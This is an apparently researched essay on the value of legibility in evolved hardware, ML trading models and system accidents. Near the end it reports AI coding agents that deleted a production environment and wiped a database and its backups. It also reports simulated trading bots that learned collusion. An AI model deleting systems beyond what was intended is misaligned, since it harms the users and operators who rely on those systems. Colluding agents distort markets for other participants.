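In his 1997 paper, Thompson reported that the best circuit's score dropped by about 7 per cent when he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip. Another member of the population was almost perfect in the new place, and 100 more generations restored full performance. People often say that the circuit failed on a second chip. Thompson expected that it would, but a trial on about ten different chips was still only a plan. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside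 it or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

Thompson says that human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can work out what it will do. The same restrictions help a manufacturer make a million copies that behave alike. Competition can therefore favour some of the habits that make circuits readable, even if no buyer cares about reading them. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* found no mainstream use of evolved hardware some 25 years later. This is only modest evidence of selection against it, because the chip family that made such experiments easy was discontinued.

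Evolution had more practical success with an antenna. For NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, Linden, Hornby and colleagues described antennas as lists of instructions such as "add a wire" and "rotate", and let a program vary the lists. Simulations scored each antenna on how well it accepted power from the transmitter and how strongly and evenly it radiated in the required directions. The winner looked like a bent paper clip. It flew in March 2006 and was the first evolved hardware in space.

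The team reports an efficiency of 93 per cent for two evolved antennas mounted on a model of the spacecraft, against 38 per cent for two conventional ones. But a later paper from the project, *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, describes the evolved and hand-designed antennas as comparable in performance. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

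The mission changed its orbit while engineers were testing the first evolved antenna, and they had a replacement in less than a month. In the illustrative model of the firm, the cost of rebuilding an unreadable artifact could erase its advantage. Rebuilding this antenna was quick because the engineers could rerun the search, but they first had to understand why the old design would fail in the new orbit. It had four identical arms, and that symmetry leaves a blind spot directly overhead, where the new orbit required a signal. They used this principle to restrict the search to designs with a single arm, although the final design had no readable principle of its own.

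### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* contrasts highly automated digital design with radio chips, which Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the university's work on them, calls "fundamentally handcrafted". An engineer usually starts from familiar parts, such as spiral coils, and adjusts their dimensions. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used inverse design instead. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* sets out the procedure:

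1. The team divided a small square of chip into pixels, each with or without metal, and simulated many patterns. With the results it trained neural networks to predict how a pattern scatters and radiates electromagnetic waves, using a separate network for each size of square.
2. A program generated 4,000 random patterns, and a network predicted the behaviour of each.
3. The program kept the patterns closest to the wanted behaviour, altered them at random to make another 4,000, and repeated the contest.
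4. The team had some of the winning designs manufactured and measured them. They performed much as the networks had predicted.

The networks matter because the search is so large. A square 300 micrometres across has 15 × 15 pixels, which allow 2²²⁵ (about 5 × 10⁶⁷) patterns. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) explains that full simulation is too slow to repeat at every step. With the networks, a design of this size took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

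That 2023 paper reports a complete amplifier with a generated output matching network, the metal that transfers power from the transistors to whatever comes next. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, with a maximum output of roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts and an efficiency of 16 to 24.7 per cent. The system in *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) also chooses the circuit arrangement around such structures and produces a layout ready for the factory.

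Accounts differ on how these chips compare with human work. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You reports that the generated layouts matched engineers' designs and in some cases outperformed them. Even the more cautious account is impressive, but the strongest readable competitor would be an equally long computer search restricted to shapes that engineers can interpret. Comparing a search with hand design doesn't separate the benefit of strange shapes from the benefit of trying thousands of them.

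Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California get similar shapes without a neural network. Gruet (2026) describes their program in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. It starts from a readable structure such as a spiral, adds or removes one pixel of metal, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if performance improves. The designs use up to seven layers of metal, where the Princeton work used one, and a single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, equivalent to about 1,076 on-or-off pixels. Chenna estimates that producing enough data to train a network for this would take decades.

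Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips with its standard process, so they don't depend on the quirks of one piece of silicon, as Thompson's circuit may have. One is a power amplifier smaller than a grain of rice, with an efficiency above 30 per cent. The researchers say a design that would otherwise take six months to a year takes two weeks or less with their method. The method also saves chip area, which Chenna prices at $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre. Those must be prototype prices, since even at the lower one a 100-square-millimetre phone processor would cost half a million dollars.

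Thousands of trials cover a tiny fraction of the 10³²⁴ possible layouts, and a program that accepts only improvements can get stuck before it finds the best one. Nobody therefore knows whether the best design is unreadable, and by Rudin's reasoning a more orderly design may be nearly as good. The USC program scores only performance, so it does not favor orderly designs.

### What people can't understand about them

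Engineers can predict what each of the Princeton shapes will do and confirm it by measurement. The laws of electromagnetism apply to a random-looking piece of metal as they do to a coil, so a simulator can calculate the currents in it and the signal that comes out. Sengupta's statement that humans "cannot really understand them" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

They lack a rule that connects the shape to the behaviour. A simple circuit with a coil of inductance L and a capacitor of capacitance C resonates at the frequency

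f = 1/(2π√(LC))

An engineer who wants to lower a circuit's resonant frequency from 30 to 28 GHz can calculate that the inductance L has to rise by a factor of (30/28)², or about 15 per cent, which takes a somewhat larger coil. There is no comparable way to work out which pixels of a QR-code pattern to change. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, told Gruet that he can't explain "at this time" why his student's designs are better than his own. An explanation may yet emerge. Researchers could remove pixels one by one to see which matter, much as Thompson did with cells.

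The missing rule may matter very little to the designer of the next chip, who hardly needs to adapt the old pattern by hand if a new search takes six minutes. It matters more to students and engineers in other fields, who can copy the pattern but can't learn from it how to solve a different problem.

A factory can also measure a radio component directly, so its opacity is less dangerous than that of a trading model whose future inputs nobody knows. The required behaviour is a short list of numbers, and test equipment can check it across the whole frequency range. But the measurements hold only for the test conditions, and heat or nearby metal can change how the component behaves. An engineer has some idea of which changes will matter for a coil, but has to simulate or measure each one for a pixel pattern and may not think of the one that causes trouble.

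## Back-tests and surveys of machine-learning models in finance

Unlike the maker of a radio chip, a trading firm can't measure in advance how well its model will perform. It can test the model only on past data, and a worthless model may look excellent on that data. So economists still disagree about whether unreadable models earn more than readable ones.

### Secret, fast and unexplained strategies

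People call a trading strategy opaque for three unrelated reasons. A hedge fund may keep secret a simple rule that everyone on its trading desk understands. A market maker may run a rule that its programmers can read but that sends orders too quickly for anyone to watch, as Knight Capital's software did in 2012. Or a firm may fit a model to data and be unable to explain why the model buys one share and sells another, even with access to all the weights.

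A secret trading rule would become readable if it were disclosed, and people could follow a fast one by replaying its orders slowly. Neither step would explain a fitted model that even its maker cannot read. The claim that competition favours unreadable work concerns such models, so a fund's profits from a secret rule are not evidence for it.

### What a back-test measures

In a back-test, researchers run a model through past data as if they were living through it. They fit it to, say, the years up to 1986, record its forecasts for 1987, and move on a year. For shares, the usual strategy is to buy the tenth with the highest forecasts each month and bet against the tenth with the lowest. The standard measure of success is

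Sharpe ratio = average return above the safe interest rate / standard deviation of that return

A strategy that beats the safe rate by 6 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The American stock market has had about the same ratio over the long run.

The usual test of whether a result could be luck is the t-statistic, which is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a ratio of 0.4 needs 25 years of data to reach 2, the conventional threshold. That threshold is valid only if the researcher tried one strategy. If they test 100 unrelated and worthless strategies on ten years of data, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 on average, well above the market's. Machine learning searches through far more than 100 possibilities, so good results on the data used for fitting are very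 little evidence that a strategy works.

### More signals or stranger models

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) is the best-known comparison. It used data on nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016 and more than 900 signals, such as company size and recent returns. The readable benchmark was a regression on a stock's size, price relative to accounting value, and momentum (past return). The table gives the share of the variation in monthly stock returns that each method explained in data not used to fit it.

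| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Regression on three characteristics | 0.16% |
| Ordinary regression on all 900 signals | Far below zero |
| Regression that shrinks or drops weak signals | 0.11% |
| Regressions on a few combinations of the signals | 0.26–0.27% |
| Decision trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% |

These percentages are tiny, but small advantages add up over thousands of stocks. When larger companies were weighted more heavily, the neural network's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-variable regression's portfolio.

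The network used far more signals than the benchmark and was also nonlinear, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Judging by the table, between 46 and 65 per cent of the improvement came from adding signals to a model that was still linear. Nobody could keep 900 signals in mind, but an economist can look up the weight a linear model gives to any one of them and dispute it. Only the rest of the improvement required a model in which signals interact in ways that are hard to trace.

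The best networks were fairly small. Performance peaked at three hidden layers and declined with more, which Gu and colleagues attribute to scarce data and weak signals. All the methods relied on much the same predictors, led by recent price trends, so even the opaque models could be partly explained.

### What remains after hindsight and trading costs

A model tested on data from the 1990s may use signals that nobody had identified at the time. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, give the example of the link between a company's asset growth and its later returns, which researchers published only in the 2000s. To avoid this hindsight, they used either more than 18,000 signals generated mechanically from company accounts or only past returns, and used the model to find which ones mattered. The table gives the average monthly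 return from 1987 to 2019, before and after trading costs.

| Signals | Equal weights, before costs | Equal weights, after costs | Weighted by size, before costs | Weighted by size, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | 0.95% | 0.73% | 0.40% | 0.25% |
| Past returns | 1.38% | −0.97% | 0.78% | −0.29% |

Li and colleagues also tested boosted regression trees on the published signals that the earlier work had used. With equal weights, the method earned 3.57 per cent a month, nearly four times as much as with the accounting signals. It adds up many small decision trees, and the researchers regard it as interpretable. Neural networks did worse on the published signals.

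A later comparison found more favourable results for the least readable models. In *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov tested nine strategies on data from 2000 onwards. They then allowed only signals that researchers had already published, dropped the years before 2005 and subtracted trading costs. Performance fell by 57 per cent on average, and the linear models and most of the neural networks ended up behind the market. The best model was an LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier inputs. Its performance fell by only 23 per cent, and it still had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84 after costs.

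Much of the LSTM's lead came from a single episode in 2009, when it avoided the losses that most of the other strategies suffered. Its forecasts also did not consistently improve strategies that already pooled all the known signals. Still, a firm choosing among these nine models by their record would have picked one of the hardest to read.

According to Swedroe (2026), in *Machine Learning in Investing*, Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz separated the effect of nonlinearity from that of extra signals by comparing linear and nonlinear models, each with 6 signals and with 94. In the usual academic set-up, nonlinearity added about 1 per cent a month. When they excluded the smallest companies and any signals unknown at the time, it added about 0.40 per cent a month with 94 signals, which was only marginally significant, and had no detectable effect with 6. The benefit of extra signals fell less,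 from about 1.2 to 0.7 per cent a month.

Trading costs cut the overall return from about 1.45 per cent a month to 0.79 per cent, even though these strategies took costs into account when choosing trades. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) explain that a model that ignores costs relies too much on short-lived patterns in small stocks. For investors who can't bet against shares, combining nonlinearity with 94 signals added 0.27 per cent a month, but neither helped significantly on its own.

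The yearly gain in the illustrative model of the firm is therefore probably positive for large, well-equipped traders, but much smaller than early back-tests implied, and it comes more from data than from opacity.

### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, made a bolder claim, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. Their model forecasts next month's return on the American stock market from 15 familiar variables, such as inflation and the ratio of dividends to prices. It first turns these variables, G, into as many as 12,000 features of the form

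Sᵢ = sin(ωᵢ · G)

where ωᵢ is a list of random numbers. The forecast is a weighted sum of the features, and the model sets the weights from only the latest 12 months of returns.

With 12,000 weights and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of weights fit the past returns perfectly. The method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose there is one past return, equal to 1, and P features that all equal 1. The method then sets every weight to 1/P, so their squares also sum to 1/P. Adding features makes the weights smaller, which steadies the forecasts.

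Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the largest model and a t-statistic of 2.9 for its return beyond what holding the market would explain. In the slides, Kelly's advice on the number of features, P, is "Use the largest P you can compute". Kelly works for AQR, an investment firm.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what this model does. When features outnumber months, the forecast is always a weighted average of the past returns, and the heaviest weights go to months whose variables resembled today's. Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The model therefore bets that recent returns will continue, and bets more when its variables have been calm. A rule that fits on one line does much the same:

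forecast = (0.05/σ²) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + r₁₂)/78

Here r₁ is last month's return, r₁₂ is the return eleven months before that, and σ² is the average variance of the 15 variables over the year.

The short rule earned more relative to its risk than the large model, with an information ratio (a measure similar to the Sharpe ratio that excludes gains from the market as a whole) of 0.388 against 0.255. It also accounted for about two-thirds of the large model's excess return, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Almost all the gains came before 1980.

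Nagel then altered the past returns so that rises tended to precede falls. The large model still traded as if returns would continue in the same direction, and lost money. It had never learned from the data that such trades were profitable. Kelly and two colleagues had noticed that their model reduced its holdings before recessions and took this as evidence that it "learns to divest". By Nagel's account, the model reduces its holdings simply because its variables become more volatile, so the three experts' explanation of their own model was plausible but probably wrong.

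Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared the model with an even simpler rule, which uses the average return of the past 12 months as the forecast. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Forecast from the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
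| Forecast from 12,000 features | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The model also received economic data from the wrong dates in 100 separate runs, with its settings retuned each time. The version with the correct dates did no better, with a Sharpe ratio at only the 33rd percentile of these runs.

Size turned out to be a poor guide to complexity. Researchers often add a penalty z that shrinks the weights, and the number of coefficients the model can then adjust in practice is

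effective number = 1 + Σ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + z)

where each dⱼ² measures how much the features vary in one direction. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty using only past data, the median was 2.49. A model with 12,000 features was about as flexible as a regression with one or two variables.

Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings, and they discuss the difference between nominal and effective complexity at length. Laguerre (2026) offers some support in *Is sophistication a panacea?*. If the penalty is too small, a model of this kind can't beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. With a large enough penalty it usually can, and portfolios built this way did substantially better than betting that recent returns will reverse. That benchmark differs from the 12-month average, so the result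 is compatible with that of Guo and colleagues.

The case illustrates Rudin's argument that a readable model can often match an unreadable one. But someone had to find the readable model, and a firm making money from the large one would have had little reason to look. The criticism also applies mainly to forecasts of the whole market from a year of data. Models of thousands of individual stocks are trained on much more data, and Nagel accepts that they may extract real information from a shorter period.

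### Credit scores

Lenders have an easier task than traders because they see whether thousands of loans are repaid, and borrowers are slower than rival traders to change their behaviour to defeat the model. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on home-equity credit lines for a competition in explaining black-box models. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead. In the 2019 essay *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Joanna Radin wrote that the black boxes and the readable alternatives differed in accuracy by about one percentage point.

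One percentage point is 100 decisions in every 10,000 applications, which could matter to a large lender. But this was a single dataset of meaningful variables, the kind of data for which Rudin's argument is strongest. A lender that also used the text of bank transactions might find a larger difference.

### What firms run

Back-tests show what a firm could gain from machine learning, but not whether firms use it. *AI in Trading* (February 2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), gives some evidence of use. The FMSB is an industry body for wholesale markets, and the review draws on discussions with its members. It found that firms mostly use AI in small modules of larger trading systems. A typical module forecasts the price and trading volume for the next few minutes, and conventional code then decides how to split a large order. Some firms also use AI to choose the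 exchange for each trade. The review found no generative AI trading directly and no system operating without human supervision.

These are practitioners' descriptions rather than quantitative data, and members have an interest in reassuring regulators. Even so, the design they describe limits how much legibility is lost, because people can still read the code that connects the modules, though they may not be able to explain the numbers it receives.

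The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI, up from 58 per cent in the 2022 survey. Only 34 per cent said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 per cent said they partly understood it. The main reason for this incomplete understanding was the use of models bought from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all uses. Some of this opacity is therefore ordinary commercial secrecy, which a buyer with enough bargaining power could reduce by demanding documentation.

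The survey covers uses from fraud detection to customer service, so it doesn't show how well traders understand trading models. It is also two years old. In April 2026, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from CCAF, a research centre at Cambridge, described AI as rapidly becoming a central part of the financial system. In February, the FMSB had called advanced AI in financial markets "relatively nascent". Both descriptions can be right, because AI has spread much faster in office work than in trading.

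### Limits outside the model

The FMSB expects that attempts to explain complex models "will face practical limits", and advises firms to focus on monitoring outputs and on controls that don't depend on the AI. Such controls sit outside the model and limit what it may do. Trading firms commonly cap order sizes, reject prices too far from the market and limit the total position.

Each limit covers a gap in the others. Suppose a faulty model tries to buy a million shares. A cap of 5,000 shares per order doesn't prevent this, because the model can send 200 orders. If there is also a position limit of 50,000 shares, the system blocks every order after the tenth. Nobody has to know why the model placed the orders, so the controls work equally well on readable and unreadable models and are an easy way to protect outsiders.

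They don't help when each order is acceptable on its own but the pattern is harmful. In one of the FMSB's hypothetical cases, a model learns to get better prices by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, a form of manipulation known as spoofing. To catch this, a firm needs software that looks for suspicious patterns across many orders, and someone must have thought of the pattern beforehand.

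Output monitoring is also a much weaker substitute for understanding with slow investment models than with fast trading models, because slow models take longer to produce enough forecasts to judge them by. The best models in the comparison by Gu and colleagues explained about 0.4 per cent of the variation in returns, a correlation of roughly 0.063 between forecast and result. Telling such a model from a useless one takes about (2/0.063)², or 1,000, independent forecasts. A model that makes one forecast a minute produces that many in less than three trading days, while one that forecasts the market once a month would need 83 years.

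### Algorithms that learned to collude

Simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, produced a harmful pattern that no one had programmed. In the simulated market, a few informed traders learn something about an asset's value and choose how much to trade, while others trade for unrelated reasons. When the informed traders trade heavily, the price moves towards the true value and their advantage shrinks, so as a group they earn most if they all hold back. But each could earn more by trading heavily while the others hold back, and this temptation normally keeps prices informative.

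The researchers replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, as Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, summarises the design. Each program keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from placing order a when the market is in state s. After each trade it updates the entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next state)

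The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ is the weight on future profit. The formula does not include the other traders. Yet the programs learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In one, when prices are not too noisy, the programs learn to trade cautiously until the price suggests that one of them has traded heavily, and then to retaliate by all trading heavily for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable.

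In noisier markets, the programs trade cautiously because of a learning error that the researchers call over-pruning. Suppose that heavy trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, but a single heavy trade can earn from −20 to 40. If a program gets a lucky result, it tries heavy trading again, and its estimate of the earnings settles towards 10. After a bad loss, it may never try again, so its estimate stays too low. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and all profit.

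The collusion arises only when several programs trade together, so making the programs more readable would not have revealed it. The learning rule already fits on one line, and anyone can inspect the tables. The collusion shows up across the market as unusually high profits and less informative prices, which no single firm's order limits would detect.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. He is right about the word, and the distinction matters for assigning blame, but the simulated prices are equally distorted whatever the behaviour is called. A more serious limitation of the simulations is that real markets have many more participants and change while the programs are still learning. The FMSB considers such coordination likely only if firms design objectives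 that reward it. The simulations count against that view, since each program pursued only its own profit.

### Who asks for reasons

Some pressure for legibility comes from inside firms. Risk.net's article *The AI explainability barrier is lowering* reports that hard-to-understand models take longer to get approved for live trading. The delay acts like the audit charge in the illustrative model. If a model's advantage lasts three years and approval takes an extra six months, the firm loses a sixth of the gain.

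But firms can shorten the delay without making the model readable, by using tools such as SHAP or a surrogate (a simple model trained to imitate the complex one). According to the article, the analysis takes minutes in most cases. The finance researcher Daniele Bianchi, quoted there, calls the choice between explainable and effective models "a false dilemma". That is true for a manager who needs something to show an approval committee. For someone who needs to know why the model trades, it depends on how accurate the explanations are, and the experts' mistaken account of the 12,000-feature model is a reason for caution. Approval procedures may therefore select for models that are easy to explain afterwards rather than easy to understand.

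Clients also want reasons, particularly for prices. In another of the FMSB's hypothetical cases, an AI system searches a bank's notes, e-mails and trading records about a client, finds that the client has been trading less, and recommends a worse price. If the client complains, the bank may be unable to say which record led to the worse price or to show that it treats similar clients alike. A large client can take its business elsewhere, so the bank has a commercial reason to be able to explain its prices.

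The pressure to keep models explainable seems strongest in lending. WatersTechnology's *Show your workings* reports that the difficulty of explaining self-learning models to regulators and senior managers has held back their use in lending at most banks, even as banks adopted them for pricing derivatives and detecting card fraud. If the difference in accuracy is generally as small as it was on FICO's data, banks have lost little by waiting.

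## Accident reports from trading and software

If legibility helps people find and repair faults, illegibility should have caused or prolonged some accidents. It caused an accident if a competent person who studied the artifact beforehand would have missed the fault but would have found it in a clearer version. It delayed the repair if engineers knew something was wrong and lost time because they couldn't follow the artifact. Otherwise it made no difference, and a more readable version would have failed in the same way for just as long.

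### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software feature it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the accident in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted shares to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent orders for 100 at a time, Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely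 instead of stopping after ten.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. On the eighth server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning. In about 45 minutes it made some 4 million trades, which left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

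Illegibility did not cause this accident. People had written the code, and its logic was simple enough for the SEC to explain in a few paragraphs. The SEC found that a second look at the installation could have averted the accident, and that a test in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't read such messages. The reused flag was confusing because it meant different things on different servers, but someone who read only the new code would have found nothing wrong. Finding the problem required comparing the servers, which a simple program could have done.

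The evidence is stronger that poor understanding delayed the repair. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too. They had misunderstood the state of the running system, though the unread e-mails named the feature responsible.

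An output control would have helped more than clearer code. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the router within seconds, before anyone knew what was wrong. The SEC's order concentrates on such controls because the SEC was enforcing its market access rule, which requires them. The order contains much less about how long engineers needed to understand the code.

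### The flash crash

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in an afternoon and soon recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated jointly, and their explanation does not depend on any program malfunctioning. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

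A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program it used followed a rule that fits on one line:

contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule ignored price and time, and the company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In a similar sale earlier, when it used manual trading and programs that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

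| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling in a market that is already nervous about Greek debt |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of the contracts, start selling too, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and resell contracts among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilise |
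| About 2:45 | Many firms' share-trading systems pause automatically, and some firms withdraw from the market |
| By about 3:00 | Most share prices are back to normal |

The rule was harmful because of how other traders responded to it. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume alone required the program to sell about 2,430 more contracts. The rule used trading volume to measure how much more the market could absorb, but the same contracts were passing back and forth.

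Of these accidents, the crisis in individual shares gives the best evidence that illegibility caused harm. When their systems paused, firms had to decide whether the prices they saw were real. Several told investigators they feared that a catastrophe had happened and they hadn't yet heard about it. Many stopped offering to buy, so some orders to sell at any price were filled at placeholder bids of a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. No firm could follow what all the programs were doing together, even if each understood its own.

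Illegibility delayed the explanation far more than the recovery. The five-second pause worked even though no one understood the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the preliminary findings to May 18 and the final report to September 30, 147 days after the crash. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010), an early critique, found many impressive graphs but few convincing answers in the report.

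Researchers broadly agree that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't start it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that these traders often took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, ahead of slower traders. The official report drew partly on an early version of this work, so the two are not independent. The CFTC later cut off academics' access to the data, so the team couldn't estimate how much this behaviour cost others.

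The role of Navinder Sarao, a London trader, is more contentious. In 2015 the American government alleged that he had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied every order to the millisecond and concluded that his were very unlikely to have caused the crash, because they were too far from the current price and imbalances among such orders had little or no relationship with later prices. But the records couldn't rule out an effect if some firm's program was monitoring exactly those imbalances.

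Even the reason for the recovery is uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later as prices fell. Prices started to recover just after the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which the rules required late reports to carry a label. The label may have reassured traders, or the delays may have been only a symptom of heavy trading. The SEC and CFTC did not consider data delays the main cause of the crash.

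Researchers can't settle these questions by replaying the day's trading, because they don't have the programs' rules and can't reproduce the human traders' decisions. The market was barely legible even though it was highly auditable, with a time and an account number for every E-mini trade.

### Outages linked to AI

Companies and established news outlets have linked several accidents since 2025 to AI tools. In the clearest cases, an AI agent took a destructive action that anyone could have understood.

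In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to track their spending. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames an engineer's overly broad access permissions and says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Both accounts can be true, since the permissions allowed the deletion that the agent chose. According to the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, no second person had to approve the change. A reviewer could have objected to deleting the environment after reading little or no code, and Amazon has since made such review mandatory.

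The dispute over Amazon's shopping site is harder to resolve. In March 2026 the site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone then deleted the reference. Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It says that in that incident an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon fixed the problem and updated its guidance to staff. The company has an obvious interest in this version, but its explanation is specific. If it is right, the fault came from a human-readable document that no one had corrected.

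A month later Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, writes that Crane blamed the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus, while many readers blamed Crane. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes what appears to be the same incident and says that a single command deleted the database and every backup volume. Legibility had little to do with the agent acting too fast for anyone to intervene, or with one command being able to delete the backups too.

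AI contributed indirectly to some of the November 2026 outages. Advanced models had found thousands of security flaws in existing software, and companies were hurrying to patch them before attackers could use them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly applied patches to outages at several large banks and on an internal network of the National Security Agency. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on such flaws alongside 3,000 of its own staff. One executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect.

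Poor understanding may well have contributed to these failures, since engineers had to change old systems faster than they could study them. This would make legibility more valuable, because engineers can safely patch a system sooner if its connections are easy to trace. However, the public accounts contain too little technical detail to show whether the systems were unreadable or the engineers just lacked time. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, notes that officials specified neither the cause nor the duration of the security agency's outage.

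### Failures without a known AI cause

The best-explained outage of that month was Microsoft's, which cut off many people's e-mail for 23 hours and 50 minutes. According to Woodruff, a faulty fix that engineers had installed on its gateway servers in July caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect became apparent on November 12, when three ordinary conditions coincided. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

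With nearly 14 per cent of capacity missing, each remaining server was already carrying about 16 per cent more traffic. When some servers froze, the system sent their users to the others and overloaded those too. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Engineers couldn't fix the problem by undoing the latest change, because the faulty one was months old.

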